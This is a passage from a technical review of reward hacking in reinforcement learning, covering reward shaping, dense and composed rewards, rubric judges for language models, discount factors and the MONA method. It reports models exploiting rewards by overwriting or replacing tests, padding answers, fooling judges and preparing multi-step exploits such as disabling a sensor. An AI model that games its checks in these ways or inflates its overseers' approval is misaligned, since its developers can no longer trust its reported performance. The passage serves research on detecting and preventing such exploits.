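because the potential of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, discounted by the same amount. If the final state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and this does not depend on anything the agent did. (If the episode never ends, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks towards zero, provided the potentials are bounded.) The extra rewards therefore shift the return of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount. The ranking of the policies stays the same, and so does the best one.

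Suppose a cyclist is three cells from the goal and $\gamma = 0.9$. Riding straight there earns extra rewards of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, or $1.2 + 0.99 + 0.81 = 3$ after discounting. If the cyclist first moves one cell forward and one cell back, those two moves earn 1.2 and −0.7, or 0.57 after discounting, and the straight ride that follows adds $0.81 \times 3 = 2.43$. The total is again 3, so the detour only delays the reward for arriving.

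The factor $\gamma$ in the formula is easy to leave out. Using $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ instead adds $(1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$ to the reward at each step. When potentials are positive, the agent gets a small reward for every step it spends in a good position, whether or not it finishes the task.

Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward that does not have this form may alter the best policy, except for multiplying all rewards by a positive number. They trace some well-known bugs in shaping to rewards of other forms, and they describe how to build potentials from distances and from subgoals. Some shaping rewards of other forms are still harmless. In the row of cells with $\gamma = 0.9$, rewarding the cyclist for approaching and ignoring retreats still left finishing as the best plan.

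A designer can also limit the harm by giving each bonus only once, as Molinghen and Lenaerts did for beam crossings in their laser task. One-off bonuses may still lead an agent to take detours. But without discounting, if the bonuses add up to less than the reward for finishing, an agent cannot gain by collecting them instead of finishing.

### What the theorem does not cover

Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best, so if an exploit earns the highest return under the original reward, it still does after shaping. Shaping may also help the agent find the exploit sooner, if the potential leads towards it.

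Some tasks also need a reward that a potential cannot provide. In the gridworld boat race, the boat is meant to complete laps, each of which ends in the cell where it began. Without discounting, any potential based on the boat's position therefore gives a total of zero for both a lap and the back-and-forth loop. The race's hidden score describes the task correctly, giving 8 for a lap and 0 for the loop. Because this score is not potential-based, the designer has to make it the base reward.

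Training often cuts episodes off at a time limit, wherever the agent is. If the designer gives that last state its usual potential, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains in the return, and the agent earns extra reward for being near the goal when time runs out. Setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode removes this incentive.

The theorem is also about the best policy, which a training run may never reach. For a simple learner that keeps a table of value estimates, potential-based shaping has the same effect as adding each state's potential to its initial estimate. This changes what the agent tries first, so a well-chosen potential leads it to the goal sooner, while a bad one can keep it in a dead end for the whole run. Two potentials that leave the same policy best can therefore lead to different exploit rates after a million steps.

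With language models, potential-based shaping may have no effect. Group relative policy optimisation, in its simplest form, compares only the total rewards of attempts at the same prompt. Because the attempts share a starting state, shaping without discounting adds the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, to every total, and this cancels out in the comparison. Such shaping can help only if the algorithm gives credit to individual steps.

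Dense rewards for language models often come from a learned scorer instead. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) starts from the usual setup, in which a reward model trained on human preferences scores only complete responses. Using the same model to score unfinished text makes the reward dense, but the scores are often inaccurate because the model learned from complete responses, and an agent could learn to exploit the errors. Zhang instead splits the complete response's score among its words or phrases using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. The shares add up to the original score, so the agent can't gain extra reward from the split. However, the method doesn't correct the original score, so a response that the reward model scores too highly still earns a high total.

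Distance can be misleading in a similar way. Zhang notes that many methods reward an agent for its straight-line closeness to a subgoal, although there is rarely a straight path to it. For example, an agent might be on the wrong side of a wall, one metre from the subgoal, and be penalised by the square of its distance at every step. It would lose 1 per step by standing still. Walking round the wall might take it five metres away, where it would lose 25 per step. An agent that gives little weight to later rewards would stay where it is. Zhang proposes learning from experience which states connect to which, and measuring distance along those connections.

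### How people write dense rewards

Designers do not always use the safe form. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92 percent had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. They then gave 30 people with experience in the field, most of them graduate students, an hour to train an agent in a gridworld with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The aim is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without being hungry.

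A sparse reward of 1 for each step without hunger describes this aim exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Still, 97 percent of the participants added rewards for other conditions. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each final reward and checked whether it did the task as well as the best policy for the sparse reward. Only 47 percent of the participants wrote a reward whose best policy did as well in every arrangement of food and water. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83 percent of them wrote one that did.

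One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and −1 for being both. This seems a sensible ranking of the four conditions, but the best policy under it is to stay at the water and drink for ever. In the hardest arrangement, the food is nine steps from the water. Suppose the agent gets there without becoming thirsty, eats for ten steps and then walks back thirsty and hungry. It earns

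$$9 \times 0.3 + 10 \times 1 - 9 \times 1 = 3.7$$

over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. Staying at the water earns about 0.3 per step. And the trip is a lucky one, since the chance of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty is only $0.9^9$, or 39 percent.

According to Booth and colleagues, this way of thinking was the main cause of the faulty rewards. Most participants (83 percent) chose numbers by asking how good each condition was, and only 30 percent remarked on how rewards add up over time. A dense reward can avoid this problem. The best reward that Singh, Lewis and Barto found in 2009 for a continuing version of the task is dense, but it subtracts 0.05 when the agent is hungry and thirsty and 0.01 when it is only hungry. Drinking therefore reduces the penalty, but the agent keeps losing reward if it stays at the water.

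The practitioners' dense rewards did not always speed up learning, either. Booth and colleagues trained agents with 107 rewards that participants had tried and that were correct in the easy arrangements. For two of the four algorithms, the sparse reward was the best of the 107. Many participants had also tuned their rewards to one algorithm. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in the easy arrangements, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. A reward can describe the task correctly and still be hard for a particular algorithm to learn from, so this fault is separate from exploitability.

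These results give strong reason to be wary of hand-written dense rewards, but they measure how often the best policy goes wrong, not how often trained agents exploit the reward. The sparse reward also had the advantage of being the intended objective, which sparse rewards often are not. In a coding task, for example, a sparse reward for passing the tests is only a proxy.

### Experiments that vary density

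Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, found less exploitation with dense rewards than with sparse ones. They varied the reward's density, complexity and alignment, meaning how well it matched the intended objective. Each property had two levels, and they tested all eight combinations in five environments with 15 random seeds, for 600 training runs in total. Their exploit rate is the share of episodes that contain an exploit. Cohen's $d$ in the table is the size of a difference divided by the standard deviation.

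| Change to the reward | Reported change in exploit rate | Cohen's $d$ | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| From sparse to dense | −18.7% | 1.24 | below 0.001 |
| From low to high alignment | −31.2% | 2.08 | below 0.001 |
| From simple to complex | +9.4% | 0.67 | 0.003 |

Rewards that were both dense and well aligned lowered the exploit rate by 7.6 percent on top of the separate effects of density and alignment. These would be large effects, and the design is good because it varies density separately from alignment and complexity. But the paper does not explain how the dense and sparse rewards differed. A dense reward could be the fraction of a task completed or a bonus for a loosely related action, and there is no reason to expect the same result from both. The paper also names only three of the five purpose-built environments used in the experiment.

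It is also unclear whether the percentages are relative changes or percentage points. Going from sparse to dense rewards would lower an exploit rate of 30 percent to about 24 percent if they are relative, or to about 11 percent if they are percentage points. If they are percentage points, adding up the three main effects puts the combination with the least exploitation about 30 points below the average, so the average exploit rate must have been at least 30 percent. In a separate part of the work, experts found exploits in 21.3 percent of 2,156 episodes from a broader set of environments. The rate may well have been higher in the environments built to provoke exploitation.

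The effect size and $p$-value reported for complexity do not match well. With 300 runs on each side of the comparison, a Cohen's $d$ of 0.67 should give a $p$-value far below one in a billion, but the reported value is 0.003, which would fit a sample of roughly 80 runs. Accounting for similarities between runs in the same environment might explain the difference, but the paper describes no such adjustment.

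A more serious problem is that reward density may affect the detectors themselves. Shihab and colleagues used six automatic detectors, one of which checks whether the proxy and true rewards still correlate over windows of 50 steps. Under a sparse reward, most windows contain no proxy reward, so there is no correlation to find even if the agent is behaving well. Another detector flags, among other patterns, jumps in reward of more than three standard deviations. If an honest agent receives a single reward of 1 at the end of 100 steps, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so the reward is a jump of about ten standard deviations. Unless the researchers calibrated the detectors separately for sparse and dense rewards, the sparse runs probably produced more false alarms.

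False alarms could account for much of the difference between sparse and dense rewards. The reported precision in this experiment was 77.1 percent, so about 23 percent of the episodes that the detectors flagged were not exploits. If the detectors flagged 30 percent of all episodes and every false alarm occurred in a sparse run, false alarms would account for almost 14 of the 18.7 percentage points. Even this extreme case leaves some difference, but the experiment is weak evidence for the size of the effect. The experiment comes from the original July 2025 version of the paper, which Shihab and colleagues revised in January 2026 under a new title, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*.

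A 2026 Stanford student project on repairing faulty programs produced the opposite result. A small network decided at each step what a language model should do next, such as edit the program, write a new test, run the tests or stop. The students trained only this network, not the language model, using proximal policy optimisation, a common algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The sparse reward was 1 for stopping with all the visible tests passing. The dense reward added eight small terms to encourage careful checking, including 0.02 for running the tests after an edit, 0.05 for each valid new test and 0.10 for each new test that caught a bug.

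The agents trained with the sparse reward solved about 74 percent of 29 held-out problems, while those trained with the dense reward solved none in any of the five runs. Four of the dense-reward runs had solved 80 to 90 percent of a smaller sample of problems early in training before they collapsed. By the end, the dense-reward agents spent 31 percent of their steps running tests, compared with 8 or 9 percent under the sparse reward, and chose to stop in 4 percent of steps, compared with 15 percent. Most of their episodes reached the 20-step limit. The students had already changed one term of the dense reward so that only the first test run after each edit earned the bonus, but this did not prevent the collapse.

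The bonus for catching bugs shows how such a reward can work against its purpose, since an agent can earn it only while the program is still broken. Ten new tests that each caught a bug would earn 1.5 in bonuses, before small penalties, whereas a finished repair earns 1. An agent could in principle earn both by collecting the bonuses first, then repairing the program and stopping in time for the final reward. The trained agents gave up the final reward, so they were not following the best policy for the dense reward. Perhaps training discouraged them from stopping because they could not earn more bonuses afterward.

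The project was small, with 4,000 training steps per run, and it tested only one set of bonuses. The dense reward led to exploitation, but the agents trained on the sparse reward learned little. Their choices remained close to random, and although they did better than agents that picked actions at random (48 percent), they did no better than the language model's own first attempt (79 percent).

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared sparse and denser rewards in a coding task where the model could overwrite the function that tested its code. Rewarding each passed test, instead of only a full pass, delayed exploitation slightly but not significantly, and exploitation ended up about as common.

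Agents that learn slowly under a sparse reward can still catch up with those trained on a dense one. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation. Under the sparse reward, it lost 1 per step and gained 100 on reaching the target. The dense reward also gave feedback on the direction and size of each turn. Over five runs of each kind, the agents learned more slowly with the sparse reward but performed just as well by the end of training. The comparison did not measure exploitation, but it does show that a designer with a correct sparse reward can sometimes avoid the risks of shaping by training for longer, without losing performance.

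### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement probably arises because the added rewards are given for different things. In the code-repair project, an agent could collect them by writing and running tests, without repairing anything. A reward for each passed test is harder to collect without doing the task, because a program that passes more tests is usually closer to working. Both rewards are dense, so density alone doesn't show which is safer. The results of Shihab and colleagues also fit this explanation, because alignment had a larger effect than density and dense rewards helped more when they were well aligned.

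It also matters whether the exploit earns the maximum reward under both schemes. A model that replaces the tests with ones that always pass does so whether the reward counts each test or only a full pass. Density then affects only how the exploit compares with honest attempts. Suppose that in a group of 16 attempts, one exploit earns 1 and the rest are honest failures. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the exploit's advantage in group relative policy optimisation is 3.87. If the reward is instead the fraction of tests passed, and five of the honest attempts pass none, five pass 30 percent and five pass 60 percent, the exploit's advantage falls to 2.25. The five best honest attempts get an advantage of 0.88 each, so training also reinforces honest progress. But if all 15 honest attempts passed the same fraction of the tests, the exploit's advantage would still be 3.87, because dividing by the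 standard deviation cancels out the smaller gap between the exploit and the honest attempts. Partial credit therefore reduces the exploit's advantage only when honest attempts differ in quality. Even then, the exploit remains the highest-scoring attempt, which would explain why partial credit might delay exploitation without preventing it.

The argument for dense rewards is strongest where honest success is rare. In the code-repair project, the language model could solve most of the problems on its own, so the bonuses added little, and they gave the agent something else to pursue. Partial credit could help much more on problems that a model almost never solves.

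An agent that hardly learns cannot exploit its reward much. If a sparse reward stalls training, as it apparently did in the code-repair project, a low exploit rate does not show that the reward is safe, because the same agent might still find an exploit with longer training.

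## What happens when a reward is composed of several parts?

In the code-repair project, the agents gave up the reward for a finished repair and collected the small bonuses added to it. Adding the components together makes such trades possible because the agents are trained only on the total. A designer can instead multiply the components, or count some of them only when others are high enough. These methods prevent many such trades, but each still allows some.

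### Ways of combining two scores

Suppose a grader gives every answer two scores between 0 and 1, $c$ for correctness and $d$ for detail. A careful answer gets $c = 0.7$ and $d = 0.3$. A padded answer, which lists many facts, most of them wrong, gets $c = 0.1$ and $d = 1.0$.

| Method | Reward | Careful answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $c + d$ | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Product | $c \times d$ | 0.21 | 0.10 |
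| Gate | $c + d$ if $c \geq 0.5$, otherwise $c$ | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Minimum | the lower of $c$ and $d$ | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The padded answer wins only when the scores are added. It gets 0.6 less than the careful answer for correctness and 0.7 more for detail, so the careful answer would win if correctness had a weight above 1.17. The weight needed depends on the question, and it has to exceed 7 if the question is so hard that a careful answer gets only 0.2 for correctness.

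Under the product, an answer with scores of 0.3 and 0.9 earns 0.27 and still beats the careful one. With the gate, the agent can let correctness fall to 0.5 in exchange for detail. Under the minimum, the careful answer's correctness could fall from 0.7 to 0.3 without lowering the reward, because detail is the lower score. For the same reason, improving correctness alone would not raise the reward. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) points out that multiplying amounts to gating when correctness is either 0 or 1, since a wrong answer then earns nothing whatever its other scores.

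A designer can also set a constraint, for example that average correctness must be at least 0.5, and let training maximise detail within that limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the general form, which has one primary objective and a minimum threshold for each of the others. A constraint on the average still allows individual answers to fall below the threshold. An agent that gives the padded answer one time in three, and the careful one otherwise, has an average correctness of exactly 0.5 and raises its average detail from 0.3 to 0.53.

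A summed reward can favour the wrong behaviour even when every component measures something the designer wants. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) argues that adding rewards without giving any of them priority can favour an easier secondary goal over the main one, and its example adds a reward for short answers to one for correct answers. Suppose a model solves 60 percent of its problems when it writes out its reasoning and 10 percent when it guesses immediately. If a correct answer and a short answer each earn 1, reasoning earns 0.6 on average and guessing earns 1.1. If brevity counts only when the answer is correct, guessing earns 0.2 and reasoning still earns 0.6.

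*Right in the Right Way* (2026) compares adding and multiplying two rewards, one from a verifier that checked the solution and one from a discriminator, a model that judges whether an answer looks like a human demonstration. The two methods gave similar results in a bug-fixing task but substantially different results in a countdown coding task. In the countdown task, the policy easily learned exploits that passed the verifier, and the discriminator easily recognised them. An exploit still earned the verifier's reward when the rewards were added, but earned nothing when they were multiplied.

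### Adding up the steps of an answer

The return is itself a composed reward, because it adds up the rewards from different steps. This matters for language models that solve problems in stages, where a process reward model, usually trained on human judgements of individual steps, gives each stage a score. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, compared adding these scores with taking the lowest. If step $w$ has the lowest score in an answer of $n$ steps, their method gives step $t$ the return

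$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \leq w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

The worst step and everything before it therefore get the worst score, and later steps get nothing. (In practice they used a smooth approximation.)

One of their training examples shows the problem with summing step scores. In the first three steps, the model only thought about the problem, and these steps scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99. In the other six, it tried to solve the problem and made errors, scoring 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32. Summing the scores from each step onward gives the thinking steps returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while every solution step has a negative return, so training makes thinking more likely and solving less likely. If the model had stopped after thinking, its total would have been 2.71 instead of 2.54, and more thinking would have raised it further.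 If each step's return is instead the minimum score from that step onward, the first seven steps all get −0.70, and adding good steps cannot make up for the bad one.

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 mathematics problems and tested it on five benchmarks, where it averaged 39.5 percent before training. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and the average fell to about 30 percent by step 80. Training also collapsed when they added a reward for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems. With the minimum score instead of the sum, training remained stable for more than 200 steps. The paper gives the best checkpoint's average as 49.3 percent, although the five scores it lists average 48.3. This was about the same as a model trained only on correct final answers. Adding final-answer rewards on a tenth of the problems to the minimum raised the average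 to 53.3 percent. Nearly all of that gain came from one small benchmark, so it is much weaker evidence than the collapse under the sum.

The minimum delayed exploitation but did not prevent it. Around step 270, the model trained only on process scores began to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all, and something similar happened in every experiment without final-answer rewards. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the process reward model, which scores each step without information about whether anything follows. The minimum probably contributes too, because an additional step can lower it but never raise it, which favours short answers that avoid risky steps. In a third kind of exploit, the model put its whole answer into one very long step when the baseline, the amount that training subtracts from each return, penalised answers with many steps.

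Cheng and colleagues attribute the instability partly to the size of the summed returns, which grow with the number of steps. Their comparison cannot separate this effect from the effect of good steps offsetting bad ones.

### When more of each component stops helping

The problem of composed rewards for language models predates rubrics and process scores. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording of a reply matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question. To judge the replies independently, they averaged several other measures of the text's quality and variety.

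When they trained on either reward alone, this independent score rose at first and then fell. They call the turning point the proxy point. They then fitted a surface to the results to estimate the best combination of the two rewards, which differed from the pair of separate proxy points. How far one reward can safely be increased therefore depends on the other, presumably because training on one also changes the other. The position of the surface's peak is uncertain because they fitted it to runs that each maximised only one reward. But models trained to reach the combined point did better than models trained to reach the two separate proxy points.

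With fixed weights, one component may pass its proxy point while the other is still useful, and then no stopping time suits both. Moskovitz and colleagues instead trained the model to stay close to its original behaviour while holding each reward at its proxy point. They used the objective

$$L = v_0 + \sum_i \mu_i\,(v_i - \theta_i)$$

where $v_0$ measures closeness to the original model, $v_i$ is the average return from component $i$, and $\theta_i$ is its proxy point. The weight $\mu_i$ changes during training. It rises while the component is below its target and can become negative once the component overshoots, so that training pushes it back.

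Across five random seeds, this method outperformed a sum with fixed weights, even when training lasted three times as long. Setting the targets 10 percent higher or lower made the results worse. The study tested only one small model with two rewards, and no people rated the replies. The method also needs some access to the intended objective to find the proxy points, and a designer with unlimited access to that objective would not need a proxy.

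### Normalising the total or the parts

Group relative policy optimisation usually adds the reward components and then normalises the total. Two answers in a group with the same total get the same advantage, however different they are, as both *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *BalCapRL* (2026) point out. Suppose correctness and brevity each earn 1, and in a group of 16 answers, one is correct but long, eight are short but wrong, and seven are both long and wrong. The nine answers with a total of 1 all get an advantage of 0.88, so training encourages the correct answer no more than each of the short wrong ones.

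In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose normalising each reward component separately before adding them. In the same group, the correct answer would get 3.87 for correctness and −1 for brevity, a total of 2.87. A short wrong answer would get −0.26 and +1, a total of 0.74. Their method then rescales these totals across the whole batch. Separate normalisation helps here because it gives more weight to whatever is rare in the group.

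Normalising each reward separately can give different answers the same advantage. Liu and colleagues give an example of three answers, two of which earn only the first reward and one only the second. The two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and every advantage is zero, although Liu and colleagues expect the advantages to be non-zero.

Giving rare successes larger scores can also help an exploit. If one answer in 16 contains a flattering phrase that earns a bonus of 0.01, its normalised score for that component is 3.87, the same as for a bonus of 1. A designer can still apply a small weight after normalisation, but the small size of the original bonus no longer limits its influence. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) counts the removal of scale differences as an advantage, because no component can dominate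 merely by having larger numbers. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that the method still weights rewards implicitly, and that conflicting rewards can still interfere with one another.

Liu and colleagues tested both kinds of normalisation on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They also tried a gated version, in which the length reward counted only for correct answers. The table gives results for DeepSeek-R1-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on AIME, their hardest benchmark.

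| Length reward | Normalisation | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Added | Total | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Added | Each component | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Gated | Total | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Gated | Each component | 57.7% | 12.3% |

These figures show the model improving on an easy goal at the expense of a hard one, but they do not measure exploitation, since the designers did want short answers. On the training curves for a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Of the two changes, gating had the clearer effect on which goal took priority. However, AIME has only 30 problems, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance. On the easier benchmarks, accuracy mostly held steady or rose.

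Reducing the weight of the length reward had little effect at first. When Liu and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong AIME answers changed by less than half a percentage point under ordinary normalisation. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. One possible reason is that when all the answers in a group are wrong, only their length varies, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the results also hardly changed when each reward was normalised separately and the weights were applied afterwards. Liu and colleagues attribute the small effect to the difference in difficulty between the goals, with a model learning the easy one first at almost any weight.

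### Rubrics with many criteria

A rubric is the list of criteria a language model uses to grade answers that no program can verify, such as medical advice. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. An answer that misses a critical criterion can therefore recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls "compensation". Longer rubrics make this easier because a wrong diagnosis loses a quarter of the reward when there are four equally weighted criteria, but only a twentieth when there are 20.

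Criteria with equal weights may also affect the total reward unequally. If the judge scores each criterion between 0 and 1, meeting one might raise its score from 0.1 to 0.9, while meeting another might raise its score only from 0.4 to 0.6. The first then adds four times as much to the reward, even though the judge ranks answers correctly on both. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) examines this problem. A plain sum also doesn't account for how criteria depend on one another, as *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) notes. For example, an answer could get credit for explaining a diagnosis that is wrong.

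Some designers therefore make credit for some criteria depend on meeting others. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), an answer earns nothing if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups criteria and gives an answer credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it.

Such rules work only if the judge enforces them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* examined about 53,000 cases in which the training judge accepted a criterion and all three members of the stronger panel rejected it. In 36 percent of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. A criterion that requires both A and B is in effect a minimum, but by accepting partial answers the judge treated it more like a sum.

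Every 25 training steps, the same study measured an exploit rate, which is the share, by weight, of newly accepted criteria that the whole panel rejected. With the weaker training judge, GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend. Each setting had one training run, but two larger models showed the same rise on the medical questions.

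Using a stronger judge did not fix the problems with the rubric itself. After training with the stronger judge on medical questions, the panel of three judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent when it did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by about 1.1, while factual correctness fell by about 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9. About 90 percent of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 percent rewarded being correct or leaving something out. This imbalance is a plausible cause of the decline, but no experiment tested this by changing the weights.

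Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar decline and tried to slow it. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics, and every 20 steps had a stronger judge grade the models on other benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the medical score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and then fell, while the score from the training judge rose to 72 percent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell more than 21 points from its peak. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. Many criteria, such as "well-organized", recur across prompts, so a model can reuse one template that satisfies them.

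As a remedy, Yang and colleagues left out a random part of each rubric at every step. Dropping about half the criteria raised the average score given by the stronger judge over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2 to 30.1 on medical questions and from 50.4 to 57.4 on science questions. Scores still fell from their peaks, but by less. They ran each condition only once, so the small medical gain is uncertain, but smaller models mostly improved as well.

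Randomly leaving out criteria was less effective when some of them were duplicates. If two criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50 percent chance of being left out, both are left out only 25 percent of the time. The rest of the time, the requirement still earns reward. Leaving out duplicates together worked better. An existing method gives more weight to the criteria on which answers in a group differ most. It did worse than no intervention, with a medical score of 27.0, possibly because it concentrated the reward on the criteria that the model was learning to exploit.

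### Do extra components close loopholes or open them?

Designers often add a component to stop an exploit that the existing reward does not penalize. When the components are summed, this works if honest answers outscore the exploit on the new component by enough that the difference, multiplied by the component's weight, exceeds what the exploit gains on the others. Cheng and colleagues added a final-answer reward that met this condition for the empty answers, which the process reward model scored highly but which were never correct.

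The same addition creates a loophole if some other behaviour can score highly on the new component while neglecting the rest. Wang and colleagues created such loopholes deliberately by adding bonuses to a judge's score. Their model scored 42.8 on a medical benchmark before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus of 0.5 for self-praise. This shows that one bad component can cancel the gains from the others, but because the loopholes were deliberate, it does not show how often an ordinary component would do so.

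If a reward is the product or minimum of scores between 0 and 1, adding a component can never raise an answer's reward, so it cannot reward a new trick the way a bonus can. It can still make an existing exploit relatively more rewarding if honest answers fail the new check more often than the exploit does. In Prime Intellect's experiment, the all-or-nothing constraints had this effect on the use of a rewarded word, because the word's bonus did not depend on them.

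Extra checks also help less when they share a weakness. If an exploit has a 50% chance of fooling each of ten independent judges, it fools all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. But if one judge scores all ten criteria, a phrase that makes that judge accept anything will satisfy all ten at once.

The evidence that added components open loopholes is strongest when the reward is a sum and the extra parts are easier to achieve than the main goal. Most rubrics in current use are of this kind. Fewer experiments show added components closing loopholes, and in those the added component either detected the exploit reliably or counted only when the main goal was met. None of them varied the number of components while keeping the method of combination and the quality of the judge the same. Shihab and colleagues reported more exploitation under complex rewards than simple ones, but they used the same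 detectors that may have distorted their comparison of sparse and dense rewards.

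## Does training an agent to look further ahead make exploitation more likely?

Raising the discount factor can change which behaviour has the highest return, just as changing the weights of two reward components can. The effect on exploitation depends on when the exploit yields reward. A higher discount factor favours exploits that need preparation or can keep yielding reward indefinitely, while a lower one favours exploits that yield reward sooner than the intended behaviour.

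### A loop against a finish

Imagine an agent with two options. It can go round a loop that pays 1 every 10 steps for ever, much like the one in the boat race. Or it can head for a finish that takes 50 steps to reach, pays 20 and ends the episode. Looping for ever is worth

$$\gamma^{10} + \gamma^{20} + \gamma^{30} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma^{10}}$$

and finishing is worth $20\gamma^{50}$.

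| Discount factor | Approximate horizon | Value of looping | Value of finishing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.54 | 0.10 | Loop |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 9.5 | 12.1 | Finish |
| 0.995 | 200 steps | 19.5 | 15.6 | Loop |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward for finishing is so distant that it counts for only half a percent of its full value. At 0.995, the agent counts so many future rounds of the loop that their combined reward outweighs the reward for finishing, which the agent receives only once. A researcher who compared 0.9 with 0.99 would conclude that looking further ahead prevents exploitation, but would conclude the opposite from comparing 0.99 with 0.995.

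With $x = \gamma^{10}$, finishing is better when $20x^4(1-x) > 1$, which holds for discount factors between about 0.949 and 0.993. Since $x^4(1-x)$ is at most 0.082, looping would be better at every discount factor if the reward for finishing were less than about 12.

With a fixed episode length and no discounting, the best policy does both. In an episode of 200 steps, looping throughout earns 20, and so does finishing straight away. Looping 15 times and then using the last 50 steps to finish earns 35. Every episode would then contain the exploit and also reach the finish, so a study that measured only completion would miss the exploitation. (The agent has to know how many steps remain, or it cannot time the switch.)

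A designer can also use a hard cut-off, so that rewards within the next $M$ steps count in full and later ones not at all. If $M$ is between 10 and 49, the agent loops because the finish is out of range. If $M$ is between 50 and 59, it finishes. If $M$ is 60 or more, the best plan within range is to loop at least once before finishing. With $M = 60$, looping once and then finishing earns 21, while finishing directly earns 20. But after that loop the same plan is best again, so the agent never finishes.

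Even the total reward does not always rise with the horizon. Farquhar and colleagues give an example with two three-step paths, in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. This happens, for instance, if one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100 and the other gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks three steps ahead earns 91 again.

### Exploits that need preparation

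The loop earns reward from the first round, but other exploits earn none until the agent has set them up. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-step from multi-step exploitation. In single-step exploitation, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user who then rates the reply. Multi-step exploitation takes at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. An agent might, for example, disable a sensor and gain reward from this later. A step ends when the environment returns a reward or some other response that the agent could react to, so it can be as small as one move on a grid or as large as writing a whole program.

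Their training method, MONA, is meant to prevent only multi-step exploitation. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Instead of maximising the discounted return, MONA chooses the action at step $i$ that maximises

$$r^{I}_i + r^{A}_i$$

where $r^{I}_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}_i$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of the action's later usefulness. The approval replaces the foresight that training would otherwise get from later rewards. Without it, a fully short-sighted agent would learn nothing about a task that pays only at the end.

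Farquhar and colleagues support this design with a theorem about incentives. The theorem uses a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to those it influences. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that quantity, to something included in its objective. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such chains run through every later state to every later reward. MONA's objective includes only the present reward and approval, so the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, or to prepare an exploit.

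The theorem does not remove the agent's incentive to influence the approval itself, for instance by making an action look more useful than it is. It also does not rule out multi-step exploitation, because a preparatory step might earn high approval for another reason, or the model might have learned the whole strategy in earlier training.

### Varying the horizon in Camera Dropbox

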